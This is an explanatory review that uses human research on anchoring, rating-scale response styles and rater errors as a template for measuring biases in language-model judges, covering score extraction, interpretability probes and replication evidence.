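# Human anchoring and rating response styles as a template for language-model judge biases

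## How people and language models turn a judgement into a number

A language-model judge is a language model prompted to score or compare work, usually the output of other language models. Developers now use them for much of the rating that people used to do, because they are cheap and can rate far more answers than any human panel.

Researchers in education and psychology have studied human raters for about a century and have found that a rating depends on more than the thing rated. People's numerical estimates drift towards numbers they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. People also have habits in how they use rating scales. Some keep to the middle, some avoid the bottom, and some mark everybody down. Researchers have begun to look for the same effects in language-model judges, often using experiments and statistics first developed for studying people. To understand their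 findings, one needs to know what a judge's score is and at what point in producing it these effects could arise.

### From prompt to score

The prompt in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) is typical. It tells the model to act as a fair judge and gives it an instruction, a response to that instruction, and a rubric (a written description of the quality to look for). The model must write feedback before giving a rating, which is an integer from 0 to 4. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) used a simpler prompt for news summaries. It contained the definition of one criterion, such as coherence, a description of each of five levels, and the summary. It also included the source article for every criterion except fluency. Other judges see two answers side by side and choose the better one.

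Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs it either takes the most probable one or draws one at random according to those probabilities. When the model gives a score, it assigns some probability to "1", some to "2" and so on, and the user sees one token from that distribution.

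A score can instead be computed from the whole distribution. Haldar and colleagues took the model's raw values for the five tokens "1" to "5", rescaled them into probabilities that sum to one, computed the mean and rounded it to the nearest integer. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) keeps the mean unrounded. According to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), most earlier work used the most probable token or a sampled one. The choice of method can change how answers compare. For example, a model might give "4" a probability of 0.55 and "5" a probability of 0.45 for one answer, and "4" a probability of 0.55 and "3" a probability of 0.45 for another. The most probable token is "4" for both answers, but the means are 4.45 and 3.55. Rounding the means removes this difference, because both become 4.

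The method works only if every score on the scale is a single token. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used a judge that scored answers from 0 to 100. The judge's first token was nearly always a single digit, so reading only that token would have turned an 85 into an 8. The study instead forced the judge to write its scores in a fixed format, and the judge gave round numbers.

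Developers use the number to compare systems, to filter data and as a reward in training. *PReMISE* (2026) points out that one rubric may serve all these uses, so a flaw in it affects them all. But a ranking needs only the correct order, a filter with a cut-off also needs the correct level, and a reward depends on the gaps between scores. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), finer rating scales gave the reward more resolution and often improved training, but did not consistently make the judgements more accurate. According to *Open Rubric System* (2026), rewards built from grades of single answers also depend on the judge's prior notion of absolute quality and on whether a grade means the same thing across prompts.

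### Forming an impression and placing it on the scale

*Constrained Dual Scaling for Detecting Response Styles in Categorical Data* (Schoonees, van de Velden and Groenen, 2015) describes two steps in answering a questionnaire item. A person forms an opinion, then decides which point on the scale represents it. Two people with the same opinion can choose different points, because "agree" can cover a wider band of opinion for one than for the other. Schoonees and colleagues define a response style by the shape of this mapping from opinion to scale. A person whose scale points divide the range of opinion into equal bands has no response style, while a person with wide middle bands and narrow outer ones has a midpoint style. An older model by Roger Tourangeau and colleagues, which *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) summarises, has four steps: understanding the question,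 retrieving what one knows, forming a judgement, and mapping that judgement onto the scale.

The division is useful for models too. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) imagine two judges, one that uses every point on a five-point scale and one that uses only 3, 4 and 5. The two could agree completely about which answers are good, so Choi and colleagues fit a statistical model that estimates the quality of each answer separately from the thresholds at which a judge moves from one score to the next. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) applies the idea to moral and political questions that models answer in several languages, and states that a model can change whether it says yes without changing its judgement.

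None of this proves that the two steps exist inside a model. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked for them in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* by tracing which internal components of five open-weight models carried a judgement when the model had to give a rating from 1 to 5, and when it had to answer with a label such as yes or no. Some components, in the middle and late layers, served both formats, and the researchers call these the Latent Evaluator. Others, mostly close to the output, served only one format, and these are called Task Formatters.

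Switching off the shared components made judgement collapse. It sometimes also damaged general knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a set of clinical questions fell from 78% to 48%, although switching off the same number of components at random lowered it further, to about 20%. In Gemma-3-12B, the targeted removal harmed clinical knowledge more than the random one did. So the evidence supports a shared evaluating stage in most of these models, but doesn't show that the stage is self-contained in every one.

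Feldhus and colleagues also give an example of the split's effect. Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The same impression could produce both replies, since 3 is the middle of the scale and the cut-off for "similar" may lie above it.

If a language-model judge forms an impression but reports it badly, the impression should be recoverable from the model's activations, the internal values it computes on the way to an answer. Haldar and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers trained to predict expert ratings from those values. On fluency, Gemma 3's reported scores had an agreement of −0.419 with the experts, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while a probe on 42 internal features reached 0.558. Probes also beat the reported scores in most other cases, but Gemma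 3's own scores did better on factual consistency. The size of the fluency gap should be interpreted cautiously, because the agreement measure falls when a judge's scores are consistently too high or too low, and a probe trained on expert scores learns the experts' level.

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, got a similar result for side-by-side comparison. On a benchmark where the better-looking answer is the worse one, 50 judges agreed with people 45.6% of the time, while probes on the same judges reached 84.6%, or 68.6% after controls for length and other surface features. But on two tasks where the judge scored one answer at a time against a rubric, the probes brought no advantage. This is hard to reconcile with the summaries of Haldar and colleagues, and the question is open. Mukherjee and Sitaram show that information can be read from a judge's activations and that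 changing those activations can change the verdict, but they note that this doesn't prove the judge used that particular information to reach its verdict.

### A formula for the score

For most purposes one line is enough:

**score = round(offset + slope × quality + pull of context + noise)**

Quality is how many scale points above or below an average piece a trusted panel would place the work. The offset is the score that an average piece receives. The slope is 1 when scores differ as much as the works' quality does, and smaller when they differ less. The pull of context comes from other things in view, such as an earlier score. Noise is whatever changes when the same judge scores the same piece again. The formula leaves out mistakes in forming the impression, such as taking length for merit. These mistakes recur each time the judge scores the same piece, so they are not noise and would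 need a separate term.

This example uses a scale from 1 to 10 and three essays, one weak (−3), one average (0) and one strong (+3), with no noise.

| Judge | Term that differs | Weak | Average | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | none (offset 6, slope 1) | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Severe | offset 4 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Compressed | slope 1/3 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Anchored on a 9 | pull, a third of the way to 9 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
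| Anchored on a 3 | pull, a third of the way to 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Severity lowers every score by the same amount. Scale compression raises the weak essay's score and lowers the strong one's. An anchor, a number seen just before the judgement, moves each score by an amount that depends on how far the anchor is from that score. The average essay gets a 7 after the high anchor and a 5 after the low one. The anchoring index is this two-point difference divided by the six-point difference between the anchors, or one third.

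The scores 5, 7 and 9 alone cannot reveal anchoring, because a judge with an offset of 7 and a slope of two thirds would produce the same numbers. To tell the two explanations apart, one has to change the anchor and keep the essays the same. Correlation does not help, since every row of the table correlates perfectly with the first. It can also hide large differences between real judges. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve models scored Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. Their correlations with human scores all lay between .47 and .56, but their average severity differed by up to 219 points. Asking the same judge again and averaging the results made scores more stable but no more accurate, as the formula predicts, because averaging reduces the noise without changing the offset.

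A judge's offset can only be measured against a reference. *CyclicJudge* (2026) uses the average of a panel of judges, so it cannot detect leniency that the whole panel shares. A judge's offset can also vary with what is being rated. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which reports offset and slope separately, one judge scored below the reference on six aspects of writing, by 0.59 of a level for cohesion and by 1.60 levels for grammar.

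The formula is also a straight line, so it cannot describe every rating habit. A person who favours both ends of the scale, for example, stretches one part of it and squeezes another, which only a curve can describe. Schoonees and colleagues define a response style as this kind of departure from a straight line, so a rater who takes two points off everything has no response style under their definition.

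A more serious worry is that the two steps may not be independent. If the scale affected only the second step, a judge's scores on 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 would be the same scores in different units. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six models use all three scales. The scores matched well on tasks with fairly definite answers, such as rating the similarity of two sentences. They matched much less well on the quality of open-ended answers and summaries, the tasks for which people most want a judge. Li and colleagues suspect that on vague tasks the scale changes how a model applies the rubric. If they are right, part of what looks like mapping happens while the model is still forming its impression.

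### Human raters as a template

Research on human raters gives people who study models predictions to test, measures to use and remedies to try. Human raters are known to overuse the middle categories, and *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) examines whether models do the same when they score clinical material. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) takes the many-facet Rasch model, which examiners use to separate the quality of the work from the severity of the rater, and fits it once to people and once to models. In *Guidelines for Constructed-Response and Other Performance Assessments*, written for the American testing organisation ETS, Baldwin, Fowles and Livingston (2005) say that scoring materials should hide the scores other scorers have given. If models' scores also shift toward earlier ones, deleting the earlier scores from the prompt is an easy remedy to try.

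A model can behave like a person here for quite different reasons, as *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* illustrates. The wording of a scale's labels affects people's answers because they have to work out which label fits their opinion. Wording also matters in a method that turns a model's free-text answer into a rating by comparing the answer's embedding, a numerical representation of its meaning, with the embedding of each label. Concrete, natural labels work better than survey jargon in that method, much as concrete labels help people. But the method only measures how far the answer is from each label, and has no step that resembles a respondent wondering what "somewhat agree" means.

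Scale compression can arise from arithmetic alone. A language-model judge might put a probability of 0.6 on the right score from 1 to 5 and 0.1 on each of the other four. The most probable token is then always the right score, but the mean is 4 for the best work and 2 for the worst, so the slope of the judge's scores against the right scores falls to one half. A teacher who never gives a 1 or a 5, perhaps from caution, produces similar marks. Reading the most probable token would remove the model's compression entirely, but there is no equivalent fix for the teacher. A fix that works on people therefore needs to be tested separately on models, even when the compression looks the same.

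### The senses of "anchor"

The word "anchor" has several meanings in this literature, and two of them can appear in the same prompt. In the psychology of judgement, an anchor is a number that people see before making an estimate and that may pull their estimate towards it, even when the number came from a wheel of fortune. Survey designers use the word for the labels on a scale, such as "4 = good".

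In essay marking, anchors are pieces of work with agreed scores. The raters in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) learned the rubric from "anchor responses" that illustrated each score, and the scorers' packets described in *Training Packets*, from the US National Center for Education Statistics, contain "anchor papers". Baldwin and colleagues call such samples benchmarks, and use "anchor" for the tasks that two versions of a test share so that both can be put on the same scale. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) uses the word in a sense similar to the examiners', for answers already known to be right or wrong, which mark the top and bottom of a judge's scale.

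When models are compared side by side, the anchor is a fixed opponent that every model is compared with. Comparing every pair of 22 models on a 750-question benchmark takes 173,250 comparisons per judge, as Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) count in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, whereas comparing them all with one anchor takes about 16,500. A middling model makes a better anchor than the strongest or the weakest.

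From here on, "anchor" means only what it means in psychology, a number seen before a judgement that may pull the judgement towards it. The words on a scale are called scale labels, and a scored sample is called a benchmark example. A benchmark example can also be an anchor. A sample essay marked 4 shows the rater what a 4 looks like, but it also shows them the number 4 just before they score the next essay. ETS training uses both benchmarks, which typically show their scores, and "rangefinders", sample responses that typically don't, so that scorers can practise without seeing a number.

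## Anchoring in people: the experiments and the competing explanations

The best-known demonstration of anchoring used a wheel of fortune. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked people to estimate various percentages, such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. For each question, participants watched the wheel spin to a number between 0 and 100. They first said whether that number was too high or too low, then moved up or down from it to reach their estimate. On the question about African countries, the median estimate was 25% in the group that started from 10 and 45% in the group that started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

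People also anchor on numbers they have produced themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high-school students five seconds to estimate a product on the blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. Five seconds is too short to finish, so people do a few steps and extrapolate. After three numbers, the descending product is 336 and the ascending one is only 6. The median estimates were 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending one. This gap can only come from the order. Both estimates were also far below the right answer, 40,320, but that might only mean that people underestimate how fast such products grow.

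The anchor can also be a number in the problem itself. In another experiment, people could bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble each time, or on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. Most preferred the run of seven, although it is slightly less likely to win (a probability of 0.48 against 0.50). Tversky and Kahneman argued that people start from the 90% and don't adjust down far enough.

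*Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) reported this work in *Science*. Its procedure with the wheel became standard. The researcher asks people whether a quantity is more or less than some number, then asks them to estimate the quantity.

### Measuring the pull

With medians as the estimates, the anchoring index for the wheel is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. A negative index means estimates moved away from the anchors. The index measures how strongly the anchors pulled the estimates, not how accurate the estimates are, because an anchor near the right answer can make estimates more accurate.

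Jacowitz and Kahneman proposed the measure in 1995, along with a way to choose the anchors. A calibration group first makes the estimates without any anchor. The 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates become the low and high anchors, so that the anchors are about equally extreme for every question. One of their questions was the length of the Mississippi, for which *What have I just done?* gives the anchors as 70 and 2,000 miles. The median estimate was 300 miles with the low anchor and 1,500 with the high one, which gives an index of 1,200/1,930, or 0.62. The calibration group's median was 800 miles, so the low anchor moved the median 500 of a possible 730 miles (0.68), and the high anchor moved it 700 of a possible 1,200 (0.58).

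Reviews of many experiments usually report a different measure, Hedges' g. This is the difference between the two groups' mean estimates divided by the standard deviation of estimates within the groups, with a small correction for sample size. If estimates of a percentage have a standard deviation of 20 points, a g of 0.8 means that the groups differ by 16 points. When a rater gives nearly the same answer every time, the standard deviation is tiny, so a slight shift produces a very large g while the index stays small. This matters for language models because their repeated answers often vary much less than the answers of a group of people.

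### How the effect has held up

Anchoring has held up, while many other findings in psychology have failed to replicate. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis in *Management Science*, collected 2,601 effect sizes, of which 1,280 compared a high anchor with a low one. The average effect size was g = 0.825 (95% confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884), and it stayed large after corrections for publication bias.

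The results behind this average vary widely, and about 94% of the variation reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance in who took part. Simonsohn (2015), in *"The" Effect Size Does Not Exist*, used anchoring as his example of why such an average is hard to interpret. The effect depends on the subject of the estimate, the participants' expertise and how informative the anchor seems, and nobody can say how much weight each kind of experiment should get. The average of 0.825 therefore describes the experiments that psychologists chose to run and isn't a forecast for a new task.

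The meta-analysis found smaller effects, or none, when the anchor was a random number, when it came from another dimension (such as a weight before an estimate of height), and when people saw it only incidentally. Effects were also smaller in experiments that paid for accuracy or tried to debias participants. But experiments that pay participants may differ from the others in many ways, so comparisons between experiments cannot isolate the cause. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* avoided this problem by varying the conditions within one preregistered study of 1,968 people. More extreme anchors and mental load strengthened anchoring, while debiasing and less informative anchors weakened it. Payment had little or no effect, as Tversky and Kahneman had found.

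The results for incidental numbers are especially relevant to stray numbers in a prompt. In 2008 Clayton Critcher and Thomas Gilovich reported that people thought a football player was more likely to make a tackle behind the line when his shirt number was 94 than when it was 54. In another experiment, people were willing to pay more for a meal at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. *Incidental environmental anchors*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists two attempts to repeat this work, and neither reproduced the effect. The larger one, part of Many Labs 2, found a standardised difference of 0.04, against 0.30 in the original. In the other, *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?*, Shanks, Barbieri-Hermitte and Vadillo (2020) ran three studies and found no reliable effect of incidental numbers but a robust effect of the standard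 anchoring procedure. They conclude that people have to think explicitly about a number before it anchors them.

*Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* (2021) reanalysed the published experiments and similarly found an effect close to zero after correcting for publication bias. The pattern of results implied that about 6 in 100 such tests would come out significant, compared with the 5 expected by chance. One stronger result came from an auction of 1,477 classic cars, where bids rose slightly with the price of the previous car. Bidders had presumably paid attention to that price, which was also for a car. Their situation is closer to that of a rater who has just marked another essay than to that of someone who has seen a number on a shirt.

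The effect is also much more stable for groups than for individuals. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2024) examined 41 studies with 9,825 participants and found that people who were strongly anchored on one question were only slightly more likely to be strongly anchored on another. The average correlation between questions was about .13. The median study had six questions, which at that correlation gives a reliability (Cronbach's alpha) of about .46. It would take about 17 questions to reach .7, the usual minimum.

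A few studies did produce consistent scores, but mostly because the scores reflected how large a person's answers tend to be. When all the anchors are high, a person who tends to give large numbers ends up close to them and looks easily anchored. Röseler and colleagues therefore recommend giving every participant both high and low anchors. The same precaution applies to language-model judges, since a lenient judge that sees only high anchors would look anchored too. The low correlations don't cast doubt on the anchoring effect, because if anchoring moves everybody by roughly the same amount, there are few stable differences between people to measure.

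### How people arrive at an anchored estimate

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start at the anchor and move away from it but stop too soon. Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons, in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, describe a later version by Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich, in which people try values further and further from the anchor until they reach one that is plausible enough. For example, someone who finds anything from 25% to 45% plausible for African countries' share of United Nations membership would stop at 25% when starting from 10%, and at 45% when starting from 65%, which were the median estimates in the wheel experiment.

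If this is how anchoring works, people who have less time should stop closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) formalized the theory in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* and tested this prediction in four studies with 898 participants. Time pressure did not bring estimates closer to the anchors. Mental load should also cut adjustment short, but the evidence conflicts. Load strengthened anchoring in the metastudy, but not in the replications of earlier experiments that Röseler (2024) reports, which had 657 participants in total.

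Röseler, Incerti and colleagues would discard the current model of adjustment, though they still consider adjustment the most promising approach. The metastudy's results fit adjustment better than selective accessibility, but they also fit a noise account, in which an anchor has more influence when a person's own estimate is less certain. People may therefore start from the anchor, as the adjustment account holds, even if they don't adjust step by step until time runs out.

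Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack's selective accessibility account explains anchoring through memory. To decide whether the Eiffel Tower is taller or shorter than 800 metres, people consider whether it could be 800 metres tall, which brings to mind facts that fit a very tall tower. Those facts are still easy to recall when they estimate the height. On this account, the anchor changes what people think about the tower, so its effect should last for some time, even if they see other numbers before estimating. *Anchoring without scale distortion* (Bahník, 2021) cites an experiment by Mussweiler in which the anchor still affected estimates a week later.

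The theory also implies that an anchor's effect should depend on which object people compare with it, but often it doesn't. In experiments by Daniel Mochon and Shane Frederick, a price shifted people's estimates of a camera's cost by about as much whether they had compared that price with the cost of the camera or of a satellite navigation device. Facts about navigation devices shouldn't make a camera seem expensive. Bahník points to other work in which the object did make a difference, so the question remains open. But Röseler, Incerti and colleagues cite several failures to replicate a key result of the theory, and the metastudy's results fit adjustment better.

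Numeric priming is a simpler idea, in which seeing 65 makes 65 and nearby numbers come to mind more easily, and one of them becomes the answer. The number's meaning and unit wouldn't matter, and people wouldn't need to compare it with anything. The football shirt and restaurant name studies tested this, and the failed replications are strong evidence against it. The weak effect of anchors from other dimensions is also strong evidence against it, because 65 kilograms should prime an answer of 65 metres as well as any other 65 does. This evidence doesn't rule out priming in language models, though, because a model's next token depends directly on the preceding text.

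People may also treat the number in the question as a hint. If a researcher asks whether the Mississippi is longer than 2,000 miles, a participant can reasonably assume that 2,000 is a plausible length, and someone who knows little about rivers would be sensible to move their estimate towards it. If this partly explains anchoring, a number from a well-informed source should shift estimates more than an arbitrary one, and random and uninformative anchors do have weaker effects. Hints cannot be the whole explanation, though, because participants in the wheel experiment watched the number come up by chance and still moved their estimates towards it.

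On this account, anchoring may not always be a bias. An examiner who sees that a competent colleague gave an essay a 4 has learned something about the essay, and moving towards 4 may improve the mark. Measuring how much of the movement is unjustified requires an anchor that carries no information, such as a randomly assigned score. The rater must also know that the score is random, because otherwise they could mistake it for a colleague's real score and reasonably move towards it.

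### Anchoring in the use of the scale

The remaining two explanations concern the numbers people give as answers. Under both, part of anchoring comes from how people use a scale, as response styles do.

Frederick and Mochon's scale distortion theory holds that an anchor changes what the numbers on a scale seem to mean, not a person's impression of the object. Lewis and colleagues give the example of a giraffe's weight. A person may think 1,000 pounds is about right, but 1,000 pounds seems enormous after they have considered 15 pounds. They then choose a smaller number, even though their idea of the giraffe hasn't changed.

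This explains why the object of the comparison often makes no difference, and why an anchor usually has no effect on an estimate in different units. Mochon and Frederick found that estimating the weight of a raccoon affected people's next estimate, the weight of a giraffe, but estimating the weight of a tricycle did not. They take this to mean that the objects must belong to similar categories.

If an anchor works by distorting the scale, another number on the same scale should soon override its effect. Bahník tested this with 512 people in Prague. A display like a slot machine gave each participant a random number from 1 to 1,000 for each of 13 objects, including the Eiffel Tower and a football field. Participants said whether each object's height, length or distance in metres was larger or smaller than its number. After all 13 comparisons, they estimated the actual values in the same order,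 so 12 questions about other objects always separated each anchor from its estimate.

Across their full range, from 1 to 1,000 metres, the anchors still raised the average estimate by 234 metres, an anchoring index of about 0.23. The estimate that people had given just before, which should have been the main source of distortion, had about a seventh of that effect, and this was not reliable across objects. The anchor from the question before the matching comparison had no detectable effect.

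Bahník's result shows that anchoring can occur without a fresh distortion of the scale, but it doesn't rule out the theory. Participants may have formed an estimate during the comparison, while the scale was distorted, and remembered it later. They may have recalled the anchor itself when making the estimate. Or they may have treated the height of a tower and the length of a ship as separate scales, although both are in metres. Bahník considers scale distortion a good explanation of one special case, in which the estimate for one object influences the estimate for the next. Scoring a pile of essays is much like this case.

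Lewis and colleagues propose that people anchor because they avoid answers that feel extreme, and that answers far from the anchor feel extreme. They tested this explanation, extremeness aversion, in seven studies with 5,279 participants. In Study 5, people forecast the total points in basketball games after seeing an expert's prediction. Each participant could move away from the prediction by at most 6 points plus the last digit of their phone number. Participants knew that these limits, which ran from 6 to 15 points, were arbitrary.

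People avoided the end of their allowed range. Of those who could move by at most 6 points, 44% moved the full 6, while 57% of those who could move by up to 15 moved by 6 or more. The payment scheme makes this more convincing because it gave people with a limit of 6 more reason to move by 6 than people with a limit of 15. It rewarded the forecast closest to the result among those a participant was allowed to make, so a person with a limit of 6 would win by moving the full 6 whenever the true total lay at or beyond that limit.

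In Study 6, every participant saw the same row of numbers, and only the buttons under the numbers differed, from 11 for people with the smallest limit to 29 for people with the largest. This addressed the possibility that participants with the wider range had been anchored on its ends, for instance on a maximum of 215 instead of 206. Participants were again less willing to move by a given amount when that amount was at the end of the range they could choose from.

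These studies support a modest version of the claim. They show that arbitrary limits affect how far people move from an anchor, but most anchoring experiments set no such limits, so extremeness aversion may account for only a small part of the usual effect. In most of the studies the anchor was also useful information, such as an expert's forecast or a current share price, so staying close to it was sensible.

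Study 5 nonetheless resembles a familiar problem with rating scales, which is that some raters will not give a 1 or a 5. Participants for whom a six-point move was the end of the range avoided it more than those for whom it was well inside the range. Scale distortion resembles a momentary response style. On a short scale, anchoring and avoidance of the end points can conflict. After seeing a 5 on a scale from 1 to 5, a rater may feel pulled towards 5 but still avoid it because it is the end point, so that high anchors seem weaker than low ones.

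Tversky and Kahneman had already found that the form of the answer can create an anchor. For 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, they asked one group for a value that the true figure had only a 10% chance of falling below, or only a 10% chance of exceeding, which corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. A second group saw the first group's median values and stated the odds themselves. Their median answer was 3 to 1. Tversky and Kahneman argued that both groups adjusted too little from a starting point, which was a best guess for people naming values and even odds for people naming odds. The first group therefore appeared overconfident and the second underconfident.

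Anchoring can also disappear when the answer format changes. Two of the four time-pressure studies by Röseler, Incerti and colleagues replaced the typed number with a visual scale or a choice between two options, and neither found anchoring. If the anchors had changed what people believed about the objects, the effect should have appeared in these formats too. This suggests that part of anchoring arises when people produce a number, though the new formats also differed from the classic procedure in other ways, such as allowing faster answers.

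### Signatures to test for

No single theory explains all of these results, so a test for anchoring in a new kind of rater is better based on the observed pattern of the effect than on any one proposed mechanism. Five features of the human pattern can be tested.

- Direction: estimates after a high anchor are higher than estimates after a low one. The test needs both anchors and a condition without any, because a rater whose scores rise after every number, high or low, is not anchored. It is also best to place the anchors on either side of the unanchored estimate.

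- Dose response: a more extreme anchor moves estimates further. The metastudy found this, and so did *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully*, which reports two preregistered experiments with 567 people. The anchoring index can fall at the same time. If an anchor of 90 had raised the median in the wheel experiment from 45% to 50%, the gap between the groups would have grown from 20 points to 25, but the index would have dropped from 0.36 to 0.31. At least three anchors are needed to see the shape of the curve.

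- Relevance of the anchor: a number that bears on the question pulls more than one that doesn't, and a number that people merely happen to see does almost nothing. A researcher can test this by presenting the same number as an earlier score for the same work, as a score for different work, and as a page number. A rater that moved equally in all three cases would fit numeric priming better than it fits the human evidence.

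- Uncertainty: people who know more about the question move less. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of the large meta-analysis, found this both across published studies and in its own experiment, and the trained experts in *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully* were less anchored than novices. Knowledge doesn't always protect people, however. According to *What have I just done?*, anchors influenced people's estimates of their own recent behaviour as much as their estimates of other people's.

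- Resistance to warnings: telling people about the anchor's influence does little to remove it. Röseler found that a warning in advance made no detectable difference. Debiasing did reduce anchoring in the metastudy, but debiasing covers more than warnings, so a test should keep a bare warning separate from instructions that change how the rater makes the judgement.

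## Response styles and rater errors in people, and how they are measured

Response styles and rater errors are habits, so they can appear in every score a person gives, whereas an anchor affects people only after they have seen it. Survey researchers study these habits in people who answer questions about themselves, while researchers in education and personnel assessment study them in people who score others' work. The two groups need different methods because several raters can score the same essay, but nobody else can report a respondent's opinion.

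### People answering questions about themselves

*Response Styles in Survey Research* (Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, 2013) describes eight response styles, and most of the research concerns four of them. People with an extreme response style favour the two ends of the scale, and people with a midpoint response style favour the middle. Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, and disacquiescence is the tendency to disagree with them. People with a mild response style, another of the eight, avoid both end points, which resembles the extremeness aversion that Lewis and colleagues proposed as a cause of anchoring.

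The simplest measure of extreme style is the share of a person's answers that fall on the end points. Someone who answers 20 items on a five-point scale, with nine answers of 1 or 5 and two of 3, has an extreme share of 45% and a midpoint share of 10%. The items must cover unrelated subjects, because a committed environmentalist may sincerely choose the end point on every question about nature, but few people have extreme opinions about everything. Kieruj and Moors (2013), in *Response style behavior*, built an index of this kind from 18 attitude questions whose answers were only weakly correlated.

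These shares are hard to compare between scales of different lengths. A person who answered at random would choose an end point 40% of the time on a five-point scale, but 18% on an eleven-point scale.

A person who agrees with ten statements may simply hold those ten opinions, so researchers measure acquiescence with balanced items, which pair a statement with its reverse, such as "I enjoy working in a team" and "I dislike working in a team". The index is the number of pairs in which the person agrees with both statements. Kieruj and Moors used three attitude scales, each with two positively and two negatively worded items. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas warn that good reversed items are hard to write, and that people may agree with both statements in a pair because they understood one of them differently.

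Response styles can produce correlations between unrelated attitudes. One reason is that people who tend to agree with everything get high scores on the questionnaires for both. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite a study by Hans Baumgartner and Jan-Benedict Steenkamp in which people who cared more about their health also appeared more ethnocentric, with a correlation of .28. Controlling for response styles reduced it to .02. The more plausible correlation between caring about health and caring about quality fell from .40 to .20.

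### What causes response styles, and how stable they are

The design of a rating scale has some influence on response styles. Kieruj and Moors randomly assigned 6,843 members of a Dutch household panel to scales with 5, 6, 7, 9, 10 or 11 points. They found an extreme response style at every length, but only weak evidence of acquiescence. An earlier study by the same researchers found a midpoint style on scales with nine or more points. But Bert Weijters and colleagues found less extreme responding as scales grew from four points to seven. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas suggest that scale labels may explain the disagreement. Kieruj and Moors labelled only the end points, whereas Weijters and colleagues also tested scales with every point labelled and found that full labelling reduced extreme responding. The two teams also measured extreme style in different ways.

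Effort and uncertainty also affect how people respond. People agree more when under mental load, and they use the midpoint more and the end points less when they answer in a second language. Jon Krosnick's idea of satisficing, that people who find a question too much work settle for a good enough answer, would explain some of this. People also give more extreme answers on subjects they feel involved in, but that may reflect strong opinions rather than a response style.

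Response styles are fairly stable within a person. In the studies that Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas review, all four main styles persisted over a year, and acquiescence persisted over four years. By contrast, a person's susceptibility to anchoring on one question does little to predict their susceptibility on the next.

Styles also differ between countries. One study found more acquiescence and more extreme responding in Greece, Italy and Spain than in England, Germany and France. In another, country characteristics explained about 63% of the variation between countries in acquiescence and 75% in extreme responding, while socio-demographic variables explained only 1% to 5% of the variation between individuals. These percentages describe different kinds of variation, so they don't show that culture matters more than personality for a given respondent. Researchers disagree about which part of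 culture is responsible. Some find more extreme responding in individualistic countries, and others find less.

### People scoring other people's work

Thomas Eckes's chapter *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (Council of Europe, 2009) describes three common rater errors. Severe raters consistently score lower than other raters or agreed benchmark scores, and lenient raters score higher. Raters with central tendency avoid the ends of the scale and prefer categories near the middle. Raters who show halo give very similar scores on conceptually distinct criteria, perhaps because one general impression influences all the scores.

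A fourth error, restriction of range, is using only a narrow part of the scale, whether at the top, middle or bottom. A rater who gives only 4s and 5s out of 5 restricts the range without favouring the middle. Raters can also be inconsistent, meaning they don't give similar scores to students of similar ability. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) treats this as a separate characteristic.

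Some of these errors look like response styles but behave differently. For example, leniency and acquiescence both lead to high scores when a high score means a good essay. If the scale measured how bad an essay was, a lenient rater would give low scores, while an acquiescent respondent would still tend to agree that the essay was bad. Central tendency is closer to midpoint style, but raters can have a motive that survey respondents lack. If someone will compare their scores with a colleague's, a middling score is safe because it can't differ from the colleague's by more than about half the scale.

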